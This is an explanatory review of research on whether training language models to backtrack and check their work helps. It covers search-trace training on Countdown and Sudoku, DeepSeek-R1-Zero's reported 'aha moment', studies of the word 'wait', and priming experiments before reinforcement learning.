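A search-trained model writes much more text per puzzle than a clean-trained one, so it uses more compute when each gets a single attempt. Qin and colleagues compared the two at equal compute. For Countdown, they trained 17-million-parameter models either on depth-first searches of 500,000 puzzles or on clean solutions to the 57% that the search had solved. For Sudoku, they used 38-million-parameter models and about 2.8 million hard puzzles, each with only about 20 of its 81 cells filled in. The Sudoku search program makes standard deductions, guesses when they run out, and goes back when a guess fails, which solves 98% of the puzzles.

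The researchers tested each model on 200 new puzzles. The search-trained models could write traces of up to 4,096 tokens. The clean-trained models drew n independent solutions and got credit if any of them was right, which is best-of-n sampling with a perfect checker. A fair comparison has to match compute rather than just tokens, because a transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones and so uses more compute per token on longer texts. By the researchers' formula, one 4,096-token trace from the Countdown model takes about as much compute as eleven 512-token solutions, although it has only as many tokens as eight of them.

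On Countdown, the clean-trained model did better at every compute budget. At the largest budget, it solved roughly 70% of the puzzles, while the search-trained model solved 51% (102 of 200). But on Sudoku, the search-trained model did better at every budget.

One of the two reasons Qin and colleagues give for the poor result on Countdown is that the model had learned a prescribed search strategy. It tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles as the depth-first program, while the clean-trained model solved most of its puzzles within ten attempts. The quality of the traces also seems to have limited the model's performance. Increasing its size from 3 million to 144 million parameters did not improve its results, although larger clean-trained models did better. Gandhi and colleagues' search-trained model had 250 million parameters and also learned from traces that succeeded 57% of the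 time, and it too solved 51% of new puzzles. On Sudoku, where almost all of the training searches succeed, larger search-trained models did better.

Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies improved accuracy on Countdown, but the model still did worse than the one trained on clean solutions. Its accuracy was close to what perfect execution of those strategies would have given, so the strategies themselves were limiting its performance.

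The other reason is verbosity. A model that writes out every move doesn't need to learn to look ahead without writing. To test this, Qin and colleagues trained a model on searches with the last step left out. In the puzzle above, this would mean abandoning 18 and 11 without writing out the totals 7 and 29. The model solved 124 of the 200 puzzles, compared with 102 for the model trained on full searches. They describe its performance as comparable to the clean-trained model's, but add in their summary that the clean-trained model kept an edge, especially at larger budgets. They also claim that the new model solves everything the full-search model did and more, but their figures include 19 puzzles that only the full-search model solved. The new model still solved 22 more overall, so a good part of backtracking's disadvantage on Countdown came from how much the model wrote about each dead end.

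### Why Sudoku came out differently

A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes three moves, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 cells to fill. The simple model of retries and restarts therefore predicts that backtracking helps much more on Sudoku.

Qin and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the depth of each game. They made Countdown deeper by joining two puzzles, so that the model had to reach a partial goal with the first four numbers before the final target. The clean-trained model's lead shrank sharply and reversed at some budgets. They made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells, and the search-trained model's lead shrank at 38 million parameters. At 17 million parameters the two models were close in both versions, and the result was unclear. The evidence for the depth explanation is good but not conclusive, because it comes from two modified games with 200 puzzles per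 condition.

The result on Countdown also depends on the checker. When Qin and colleagues took the clean-trained model's most common answer, instead of counting a problem as solved if any sample was correct, extra samples gave almost no improvement over a single attempt. Countdown problems often have several valid solutions, which makes voting less effective, but a clean-trained model still needs some way to identify a good sample in order to benefit from drawing many.

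### What reinforcement learning did to each model

Qin and colleagues then continued training both Countdown models on the same puzzles with GRPO, an outcome-based reinforcement learning method. The search-trained model improved at every compute budget. At the largest, it solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, while the depth-first program had solved 57% of the training puzzles. Its mistakes also matched the program's less closely than before, so it was no longer just imitating the program's strategy.

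The clean-trained model improved most on its first attempt, solving 82 of the 200 puzzles (41%) after reinforcement learning. It could already solve all 82 within 64 samples before that training. Reinforcement learning made these solutions much more likely but reduced the variety of the model's samples, so additional attempts helped less than before.

Reinforcement learning therefore removed the search-trained model's disadvantage on Countdown without giving it a clear lead. The search-trained model ended up about as accurate as the clean-trained model had been before reinforcement learning when given many samples and a perfect checker. When there was only enough compute for one short answer, the clean-trained model was the stronger option after reinforcement learning. Qin and colleagues ran reinforcement learning only on Countdown, so their results don't show whether a habit of backtracking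 generally makes reinforcement learning more effective.

### Why the results are compatible

The early studies and Qin and colleagues' equal-compute test seem to disagree about Countdown, but their clean-trained models had different resources at test time.

| Study | What the clean-trained model could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues, Countdown | Write one solution | Search training ahead, 51% to 26% |
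| Yang and colleagues, Countdown | Write one solution, against up to 32 samples for the other model | Backtracking method ahead, 74% to 29% |
| Ye and colleagues, school mathematics | Write one solution of similar length | Error training ahead, about 94% to 78% on the hardest problems |
| Qin and colleagues, Countdown | Draw as many solutions as equal compute allows | Clean training ahead, roughly 70% to 51% |
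| Qin and colleagues, Sudoku | Draw as many solutions as equal compute allows | Search training ahead |

Gandhi and colleagues' clean-trained model solved 25.7% of puzzles with one attempt. If every attempt at every puzzle had that chance of success, three attempts would solve roughly 59% (1 − 0.743³), more than the search-trained model's 51%. Matching the search-trained model would take more attempts in practice, because some puzzles are harder than others, but a search that visits 75 states uses as much compute as many short solutions.

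The two results apply to different situations. Training on searches helped a great deal on Countdown when the model had a single trace to produce its answer. But if the developer can sample many short answers and check them easily, training on clean solutions was the better use of the same compute, at least on a puzzle this shallow. This distinction matters less for the school mathematics result, because the dead ends there were only a few words long and the trained models seldom wrote one.

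### From small puzzle models to large ones

The largest model in the equal-compute comparison had 144 million parameters, and even Qwen3-8B is more than fifty times larger. Most of these models also learned a single task from scratch, using traces in a rigid notation generated by a program that never made an arithmetic mistake. Ye and colleagues say they don't claim their synthetic data would directly help build future models, and Qin and colleagues leave coding and realistic mathematics to later work.

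Some of the findings should still carry over. Training a model of any size to imitate traces does little to make it outperform them, so the quality of the search in the training data will matter for large models too. A long trace also uses compute that could have produced several short ones. It is much harder to predict which method will do better on a particular task. Realistic mathematics problems can need many dependent steps, as Sudoku does, which favours backtracking. They also often lack a quick and exact check on the answer, which weakens the case for sampling many clean solutions. But a trace in ordinary prose doesn't list every option in order as a search program does, and a model may return to an approach it has already abandoned.

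Large language models have also read a great variety of text before any fine-tuning, whereas the clean-trained puzzle models had never seen an error corrected. *ASTRO* (2025), a method from Meta for teaching language models to reason like search algorithms, observes that open-source copies of reasoning models build on models that already showed search behaviour before reinforcement learning. Removing the dead ends from such a model's fine-tuning data would not necessarily stop it from backtracking, so the two kinds of training could differ much less in their effects than they do in the puzzle experiments.

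## What did the "aha moment" in outcome-trained models show?

The puzzle models learned to backtrack from traces containing dead ends written by a program. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model that seemed to have learned to backtrack without any examples, from a reward for correct answers. This would show that backtracking improves answers only if the training created the behaviour and the behaviour caused the gain in accuracy. Later work gives reason to doubt both.

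### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes two main models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1's longer training began with thousands of example traces in a conversational style, so only R1-Zero shows what the reward did without examples.

For each training question, R1-Zero wrote 16 outputs. A program rewarded correct answers and checked that the reasoning and the answer were inside the right tags. The training method, GRPO, compared each output's reward with the average for its group and made the better outputs more likely. The researchers prompted the model to reason before answering but deliberately didn't specify how. Over 10,400 training steps, the reasoning traces grew much longer. According to the revised version of the report, accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6%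 to 77.9%.

The famous passage comes from an intermediate version of the model, which was asked for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squares both sides twice and gets x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. After some lines that DeepSeek left out, it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returns to the original equation and squares both sides again.

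The abandoned equation was correct. It factors into (x² − x − a)(x² + x + 1 − a) = 0, and the second factor gives the answer, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. The printed part of the restart repeats the model's first step and stops before any answer. The model may have made an error in the missing lines or found a better route later, so we can't tell from the printed passage whether going back helped.

DeepSeek's researchers made the stronger claim that longer thinking led the model to reflect and explore alternatives, and that this significantly improved its performance on mathematics and code. Their evidence was a training run in which accuracy, trace length and the use of "wait" all increased. But many other things changed during the run. At step 8,200, for example, the developers doubled the maximum output length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and trace length jumped. To show that reflection caused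 part of the improvement, the researchers would have needed to suppress it and measure how much performance fell, but they did not report such a test.

### Was the behaviour already there?

The first challenge came within weeks, when Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for reflection in base models before any reinforcement learning, in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*. (This is Zichen Liu's group, not the Liu and colleagues who studied the reuse of intermediate results.) They sampled eight responses to each of 500 competition mathematics questions from several families of base models and searched for phrases that suggest reflection. Every family except Llama 3 already produced such phrases. They also found what they called superficial self-reflection, in which a model reconsiders its work without necessarily reaching a right answer.

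That first study did not include DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model behind R1-Zero. The same group later ran it on 500 questions in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and found that it reflected fairly often. In one response it wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often, but its responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without. This accuracy comparison has the same problem as other raw comparisons, because models reflect more on questions they find hard.

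The first study also left "wait" out of its list of phrases because the word may not signal reflection. This matters for the comparison with DeepSeek's results because *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that "wait" made up about 97% of the reflections a keyword list detected in the outputs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. How often a base model appears to reflect can therefore depend heavily on the definition used. By contrast, *SRPO* (2025) reports little checking early in reinforcement learning and more reflection and backtracking as training went on. However, its keywords include "but" and "maybe", which are common in ordinary prose.

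In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of 120 models and model versions. They compared reinforcement learning runs that started from base models with and without the word. The table shows some of their results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Base model (training recipe) | Accuracy before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after |
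|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (GRPO) | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
| Qwen3-4B (General-Reasoner) | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| MiMo-7B (RL-Zero) | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |
| OLMo-3 7B (RL-Zero) | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

In 17 of 18 runs from base models that lacked the word, all except the Qwen3-4B run, the word stayed almost absent while accuracy rose. Other openers, such as "hmm" and "hold on", did not replace it. The median accuracy gain across all 18 runs was 42.9 points.

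In most cases the word came from training data. The developers of OLMo-3 released checkpoints from every stage of training, so Kou and colleagues could track when the word appeared. It was nearly absent after pretraining, at 0.04 uses per 1,000 tokens, but rose to 4.03 after a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. Of 14 models that were trained on reasoning traces and whose base models lacked the word, 13 began using it.

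The effect of reinforcement learning on the inherited word "wait" varied. The OLMo-3 and MiMo recipes made it more common, but another version of GRPO did not, even when training started from the same base model. In another experiment, GRPO removed the word from a model that had learned it through fine-tuning. All of these methods reward correct answers, so a rise in "wait" during training is weak evidence that using the word increased reward.

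The accuracy gains in the first two rows of the table exaggerate how much the models learned, because a base model can score below its ability when the prompt format is unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of MATH-500 when given only the question, not far below the 76.0% it reached after training in the other study. The two groups used different sampling settings, but a large part of the 59-point gain, which the model made without writing "wait", probably came from adapting to an unfamiliar prompt format.

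The word may still carry information where it does occur. Kou and colleagues gave models the start of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and checked whether a word such as "wait" or "actually" appeared within two sentences. After training with the OLMo-3 recipe, these words distinguished errors from correct steps better than before (a better signal, in the earlier model of error detection), though the model also used them more readily in general (a lower threshold).

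### Why the traces grew longer

Longer traces were the other sign that R1-Zero had learned to reflect. Liu and colleagues argue that some of the growth in length may come from a flaw in GRPO. The standard formula scores each output by comparing its reward with those of the rest of its group, then divides the output's contribution to the training objective by its length.

Suppose one of four outputs is right and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each wrong output scores (0 − 0.25)/0.43, or about −0.58. The penalty per token is ten times as large in a wrong output of 500 tokens as in one of 5,000 tokens, so training discourages short wrong answers more strongly than long ones. Among right answers, training favours short ones.

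The group removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation, then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with the original and corrected formulas. With the original, responses kept getting longer even when the reward was improving only slowly. The corrected formula prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. Responses still grew at first with the corrected formula, so the bias explains only part of the growth. How much it contributed to R1-Zero is unclear, because the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each output as a whole and doesn't show a division by length.

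### A million traces from smaller models

Neither critique measured whether changing course improves an answer. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tried to measure this by following models throughout training. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B separately on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle in which the player frees a trapped car. They saved 20 checkpoints, one every 50 steps, and sampled eight traces per problem at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random the sampling is). This produced 723,200 traces, and another 320,000 came from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on mathematics.

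They defined an "aha moment" for a particular problem and checkpoint by three conditions:

1. At every earlier checkpoint, the model's accuracy on the problem was below a threshold.
2. At every earlier checkpoint, the share of traces with a change of strategy was also below a threshold.
3. At the current checkpoint, traces with a change of strategy are more accurate than the model's traces overall, by more than a set margin.

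Aha moments were very rare. For mathematics at the highest temperature, they appeared in only 0.57% of cases, even under loose thresholds. In one example, the task is to find the minimum of a sum of fractions. The model first gets infinity, rejects it because it can't be a minimum, then switches to a standard inequality and gets the correct answer, 64. This was the only one of the eight traces that changed strategy, and the only one that was right.

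Aha moments are rare partly because of how they are defined. The definition excludes any problem that the model had already begun to solve, or on which it regularly backtracked, at earlier checkpoints. It fits a sudden insight during training but excludes a reliable habit of fixing mistakes, which could be more useful.

Most of the analysis therefore uses the broader category of shifts, the 6.31% of traces with both a verbal cue and a real change of plan. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, traces with a shift were right 2.57% of the time and traces without one 16.44%. The comparison looks very different when broken down by task:

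| Task | Traces | With a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic crosswords | 83,200 | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics | 320,000 | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.3% | about 0% | about 0% |
| All three | 723,200 | 7.6% | 2.6% | 16.4% |

About 83% of the traces with a shift come from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. If shifts had made no difference within any task, the mix of tasks alone would still have given traces with a shift an accuracy of about 5.2%. The mix therefore accounts for about 11 of the 14 percentage points between the two pooled accuracies. The Rush Hour traces can't show whether shifts help, because almost all of the answers were wrong with or without one.

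Comparing traces of the same problem removes this effect. At the highest temperature, mathematics traces with a shift were 6.2 points less accurate than other traces of the same problem, and crossword traces with a shift were 3.1 points less accurate. At lower temperatures, the estimated gap in mathematics was about 1 point or less. The 8.3-point estimate mentioned earlier combines all temperatures and is larger than the estimate at any single temperature, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though its direction in mathematics is consistent. In crosswords, the combined estimate was positive but not statistically significant.

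d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also asked whether shifts become useful later in training. Their regressions adjust for the training step but estimate one average effect for the whole run, so they couldn't detect a late change by themselves. The better evidence is a plot of the accuracy gap at each checkpoint, which stays near zero or negative throughout. There was not much training progress to study, however. Accuracy in mathematics rose by only 4 points, from 31% to 35%.

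### Do shifts cause the errors they accompany?

From these results, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts are generally harmful. Even comparisons between traces on the same problem don't establish this, because a trace often shifts after it has already gone wrong.

Spontaneous shifts were too rare in Qwen2.5-1.5B to change its accuracy in mathematics much, whatever caused them. Only 2.65% of its traces contained a shift, and 14.4% of those were right, so 0.38% of all traces both shifted and reached a right answer. Even if every one of these would have failed without the shift, shifts raised the model's accuracy by no more than 0.4 points. About 2.3% of traces shifted and reached a wrong answer, so even if all of those would have been right without the shift, shifts lowered it by at most 2.3 points.

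### Telling the model to reconsider

The prompted second pass described earlier gives more direct evidence about cause and effect. The added cue was "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose by 8.4 points in mathematics, where the second pass corrected about two answers for every one it made wrong. The gain was only 0.45 points in crosswords and almost zero in Rush Hour.

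The other two models give a more mixed picture. From the published counts, it is possible to work out what share of the wrong answers each model corrected and what share of the right answers it spoiled:

| Model, on mathematics | First pass | Second pass | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
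| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

The smallest model was as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. It gained accuracy because about two thirds of its first answers were wrong. At those rates, a model that started above about 50% accuracy would have become less accurate by reconsidering. Llama 3.1-8B lost 4.2 points, which weakens the claim that triggered reconsideration reliably improves accuracy.

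It is also unclear whether the first attempt was still in the context during the second pass. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro say only that they queried the model again with the cue appended and everything else unchanged. The model was revising its work if it had the first attempt in context, but otherwise it was making a fresh attempt with a different prompt.

They don't report an important control, a second pass without the cue. Drawing another answer from the same prompt wouldn't raise average accuracy, so chance alone can't explain the 8-point gain. But if the first attempt stayed in the model's context, the second pass gave the model more room to finish its work or fix a badly formatted answer, and a neutral instruction to continue might have helped as much. If the model started afresh, the gain might have come from the phrase "Let's think this through step by step", since similar wording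 is well known to improve models' reasoning. They also tested other cues without that phrase, but the published results for those cues show only how the benefit varied with uncertainty.

Those results have a similar weakness. In mathematics, the gain was 15.4 points on the 20% of first-pass traces where the model was most uncertain, and 5.8 points on the rest. The most uncertain traces probably include many unusually poor attempts, which a new attempt would tend to improve on even without a cue. After the researchers adjusted for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, uncertainty no longer clearly predicted success on the second pass in the main data, though it did in a smaller test with three different cues.

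The second pass also suggests that most of the original gap came from harder problems. At the highest temperature, Qwen2.5-7B's traces with a shift were 30 points less accurate than its other traces. On the second pass, which covered about half of the cases, the model was still about 20 points less accurate where its first trace had contained a shift. If the second pass was a fresh attempt, the earlier shift can't have caused that difference.

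### How much this says about larger models

R1-Zero could write tens of thousands of tokens per answer. The mathematics prompt for the smaller models limited them to 750 tokens and included an instruction to repeat their steps if they found an error. A model that abandons an approach halfway through such a short answer may not have room to complete another, so the limit itself could make changing strategy look harmful.

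The detector is strict, but it seems to have missed little in the short traces. People read 100 of Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses that contained no cue words and found no changes of strategy. The detector is less suited to long traces because it examines only the first 4,096 characters of the reasoning. Its GPT-4o labels agreed well with the majority of human annotators, but that test covered only 20 traces, and the annotators often disagreed with one another. Kou and colleagues warn that model judges can reverse the trends that human labels show.

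d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did test DeepSeek-R1 itself, but the results are hard to interpret. In the main text, shifts occur in 0 to 0.25% of its mathematics traces, while the detailed results give 4.7 to 5.2%. By the higher figures, traces with a shift were right about 20% of the time and the others about 54%. Even 54% is surprisingly low for this model. In tests by Kou and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces solved 89.5% of the same problems. The likeliest explanation is that the short output limit or the strict answer format held R1 back, in which case the test tells us little about how it backtracks when it has room to work.

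## Does a habit of checking and backtracking make reinforcement learning work better?

Outcome-based reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already writes on the way to right answers, so it has almost no backtracking to strengthen in a model that almost never backtracks. In their 2025 study of cognitive behaviours, Gandhi and colleagues proposed that this explains why the same training improves some models far more than others.

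### The same training with two results

The researchers used PPO to train two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B from Alibaba and Llama-3.2-3B from Meta, on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. PPO is related to GRPO but compares each attempt with a learned estimate of the expected reward. At each of 250 steps, the model made four attempts at each of 256 puzzles. A right answer earned 1 point and the right format earned 0.1.

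Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's traces became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

To find out what distinguished the models, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in each trace: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting (breaking the problem into intermediate targets) and backward chaining (working back from the goal, for example by looking for a number that divides the target). Before any training, Qwen showed more of all four than Llama, and more even than Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model that still rarely backtracked. Qwen's jump in accuracy coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, while the small Llama showed little of either throughout training.

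A difference in starting rates of backtracking could plausibly matter this much. The run produced about 256,000 traces. If one trace in 10,000 reached a right answer by backtracking, the whole run would contain only about 26 examples. At one in 100, it would contain about 2,560, or ten per step. But the two models also differ in their pretraining data and much else, so comparing them can't show that the habit made the difference.

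### Giving Llama the habit

Gandhi and colleagues therefore kept the model the same and changed its habits. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write traces for Countdown puzzles, with instructions to use certain behaviours and avoid the others. One set of traces used all four behaviours, one used only backtracking, and three each combined backtracking with one other behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 traces from a set, a step they call priming, and then ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

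Llama improved substantially during reinforcement learning, and matched or exceeded Qwen, when it had first been primed with traces that contained backtracking. When the traces had shown all four behaviours, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and verification and reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. Those last two persisted when the traces had paired them only with backtracking.

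Llama finished at about 30–35% after priming with control traces, which were either empty or filled with placeholder text as long as the real traces. This was much the same as without priming. Traces that showed the right behaviours but reached wrong answers worked as well as traces with correct solutions. After priming with empty traces, Qwen stopped using the behaviours and learned less well, although such traces discourage all written reasoning, not only backtracking.

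The last experiment used ordinary mathematical text instead of Countdown examples to train Llama before reinforcement learning. Verification and backtracking were infrequent in a sample of 200,000 documents, even though the documents came from collections built for mathematical reasoning. The researchers selected documents from one of these collections, OpenWebMath, that showed the four behaviours and others that showed almost none. They had a larger Qwen model rewrite both groups as questions with a line of thought and an answer. Llama then trained on 8.3 million tokens from one of the two rewritten sets before reinforcement learning on Countdown. It did about as well as Qwen after training on the set with the four behaviours, but improved only a little after training on the other.

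### What the interventions establish

In the priming and pretraining experiments, copies of one model received different text and then the same reinforcement learning, so the results are good evidence that the text made the model learn better from rewards. They don't show that a particular act of backtracking in a finished trace makes its answer more likely to be right. A habit might help early in training by making rewards more frequent and matter less once the model has improved. Something like this may have happened to verification in Qwen, which early on wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" but later tried one solution after another without commenting on them.

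Backtracking is also hard to separate from checking. Every set of behavioural traces included backtracking, so none tested checking alone. Claude was not allowed to check answers in the backtracking-only set, but a solver can hardly abandon a Countdown attempt without noticing that the total is wrong.

The priming experiment also lacks an important comparison between traces with backtracking and traces that work through the same puzzles but go straight to the solution. The empty and padded traces contain no arithmetic, so Llama may have benefited from seeing Countdown worked out in writing, with or without dead ends. The pretraining experiment makes this less likely, because neither set of documents was about Countdown and both had the same format. However, it tested all four behaviours together rather than backtracking alone, and only the instructions for rewriting the behaviour-rich set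 explicitly asked for the behaviours.

### How many dead ends the examples should contain

Cai and colleagues ran that comparison. For Countdown and Sudoku, a search program found the solution and added a chosen number of wrong branches. After each one, the trace returns to the last valid decision and continues. The third task was Arc 1D, in which the solver has to infer a rule that transforms a row of coloured cells. There, the program added dead ends by trying a wrong rule first. The researchers fine-tuned models on these traces, a stage they call a warm-up, and then applied reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy after both stages:

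| Task | Model | No backtracks | One | Two (Sudoku: five) | Three (Sudoku: ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | Qwen2.5-3B | 90.1% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Arc 1D | Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 91.4% |
| Arc 1D | Llama 3.2-3B | 91.5% | 85.3% | 87.2% | 82.6% |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 32.4% |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| Countdown | Llama 3.2-3B | 37.6% | 63.0% | 48.2% | 44.4% |
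| Countdown | Qwen3.5-2B | 35.2% | 47.6% | 32.1% | 29.3% |
| Sudoku | Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 0.0% |
| Sudoku | Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 28.0% |
| Sudoku | Llama 3.2-3B | 9.6% | 23.4% | 25.2% | 26.9% |

On Countdown, all four models did best after a warm-up on traces with one backtrack, scoring 12 to 31 points higher than with none. This supports Gandhi and colleagues' conclusion, using a control that their study lacked and traces generated by a program instead of Claude. The gap between model families also nearly disappeared when the models had the same warm-up. The small Llama scored within 7 points of the small Qwen after a warm-up on one-backtrack data, and within 2 points after one on clean data. However, these models were instruction-tuned, so their starting points were not quite the same as in the earlier study.

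The accuracies combine what the warm-up taught with what reinforcement learning added. For Qwen2.5-3B, the score after reinforcement learning with no warm-up gives some idea of how much difference each warm-up made. It was 47.9% on Countdown, 23.4% on Arc 1D and zero on Sudoku. So on Countdown, the model did worse with either the clean warm-up or the one with three backtracks than with no warm-up. Without a warm-up, the model still backtracked on Countdown, but it tended to retry the whole calculation instead of finding the error. Clean examples may have trained the useful habit of backtracking out of it.

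Training on too many dead ends can also do harm, because a model that imitates the traces with three backtracks will write wrong branches even when it could have gone straight to the answer.

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need more backtracks, with none for Arc 1D, one for Countdown and five or more for Sudoku. That fits the simple model of retries, in which going back helps more in longer solutions. But the evidence is thin, because there are only three tasks and they differ in many ways. It is also unclear whether Arc 1D is easier than Countdown. The untrained Qwen2.5-3B solved almost none of either, and after reinforcement learning alone its accuracy was twice as high on Countdown as on Arc 1D. Arc 1D may instead need no backtracks because the model learns the transformation rules so well from the clean examples that its first choice is usually right, which leaves little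 for backtracking to correct.

The best number of backtracks for Sudoku is also uncertain. Qwen2.5-3B scored 14%, 0%, 29% and 0% as the number of backtracks increased, which looks more like failed training runs than a real relationship. Cai and colleagues say that training with too few or too many backtracks may be unstable. Llama's accuracy was nearly the same with one, five and ten backtracks. We can be more confident that the larger Qwen and Llama did at least twice as well with ten backtracks as with none, and nearly twice as well or better with only one.

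Cai and colleagues also ran a small test on ordinary mathematics, using a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and MATH, a collection of competition problems. When the model was first trained on the supplied solutions, it reached 20.8% accuracy after reinforcement learning. It reached 25.7% when it was first trained on versions of those solutions that a much stronger model had rewritten to include one error and its correction. The rewriting could also have made the solutions clearer or more detailed, so the 5-point gain may not be due to backtracking.

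### Wrong content and broken order

Gandhi and colleagues' experiment shows that example traces can help a model even when they end in wrong answers. It provides little evidence about whether the steps themselves have to be right, because a Countdown trace can fail to reach the target and still contain correct arithmetic and a sensible search.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged the steps more severely. They used only supervised fine-tuning, so their results show what a model learns by imitation, not how well it then learns from rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, and on altered versions of those traces. In some versions they changed the content by replacing digits at random or removing words such as "wait". In others they changed the structure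 by shuffling steps, deleting them or replacing them with steps from other problems. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Unaltered | 66.3% |
| Different traces, all with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of the digits replaced | 62.0% |
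| All of the digits replaced | 2.7% |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written-up solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

The model kept most of the gain when the training traces contained wrong answers or even nonsensical arithmetic, presumably because it could already do arithmetic and was learning how to organise a long piece of reasoning. Shuffling the steps eliminated the gain. The model trained on shuffled steps still wrote long traces full of reasoning keywords, but more than 92% of its responses opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

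The small differences in the table mean little. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, and three of them account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points that the model lost by learning from wrong answers. Removing 20% of the keywords also appeared to hurt more than removing all of them. The losses from shuffling are more reliable because they appeared on all four benchmarks, including a 7-point drop on MATH-500, which has 500 problems.

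Li and colleagues infer from the deletion results that examples of dead ends and recovery are important. But they deleted steps whether or not they were dead ends, and the most extreme version removed the whole line of thought. To test the value of dead ends, they would have needed to cut only the abandoned branches, leaving a coherent argument. Their experiments do show that each step has to follow from what came before. This matters particularly for backtracking, because a model can't learn when to go back if the "Wait" in its training traces no longer follows the mistake.

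Cai and colleagues found something similar when they applied reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. They paired their best backtracking traces with the wrong questions, so each trace was intact but irrelevant to its question. On Countdown and Arc 1D, the reward improved slightly for 60 to 80 updates, then stopped rising. After inspecting the outputs, they concluded that the model had learned false associations between questions and traces, which reinforcement learning couldn't undo.

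Incorrect traces did much less harm when they were paired with the right questions. Cai and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning alone, collected its short traces on new problems, and used either the correct or the incorrect ones to warm up a fresh copy. On the seven tasks they could compare, the two kinds of warm-up had similar effects, except on a puzzle about self-referential statements. Most of these traces were direct attempts without backtracking, so the result shows that reinforcement learning can tolerate errors in its warm-up data in general, but it isn't evidence that backtracking helps.

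### Length, format or more attempts

The gains might come from longer traces. Gandhi and colleagues' placeholder traces are some evidence that length alone doesn't help, but a model can't do visible work in placeholder text. Cai and colleagues' output lengths are more informative. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B scored 69.7% after the one-backtrack warm-up and 32.4% after the three-backtrack one, though its outputs were of similar length, averaging 796 and 745 tokens. Length can't explain that difference, but it could explain part of the gain over the clean warm-up, after which the model wrote only 109 tokens.

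Length may have distorted the Sudoku results in the other direction. After warm-ups with backtracking, the models wrote about 7,000 to 7,700 tokens on average, and the limit during training was at most about 8,000, so some traces probably hit the limit before they reached an answer.

A familiar format is a weaker explanation. The empty traces had a suitable format but didn't help, and Cai and colleagues' mismatched traces didn't help either. In the pretraining experiment, both versions of the text had the same layout, but only one led to a large improvement.

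The habit may help simply because it gives the model more attempts per trace, and this explanation is the hardest to rule out. In Countdown, the question includes the target, so a model can try one expression after another and stop when a total matches. A warm-up that taught the model to keep trying would then help a lot, even if the model never learned to recognise a bad partial solution. Late in training, Qwen tried solutions in sequence, which fits this explanation.

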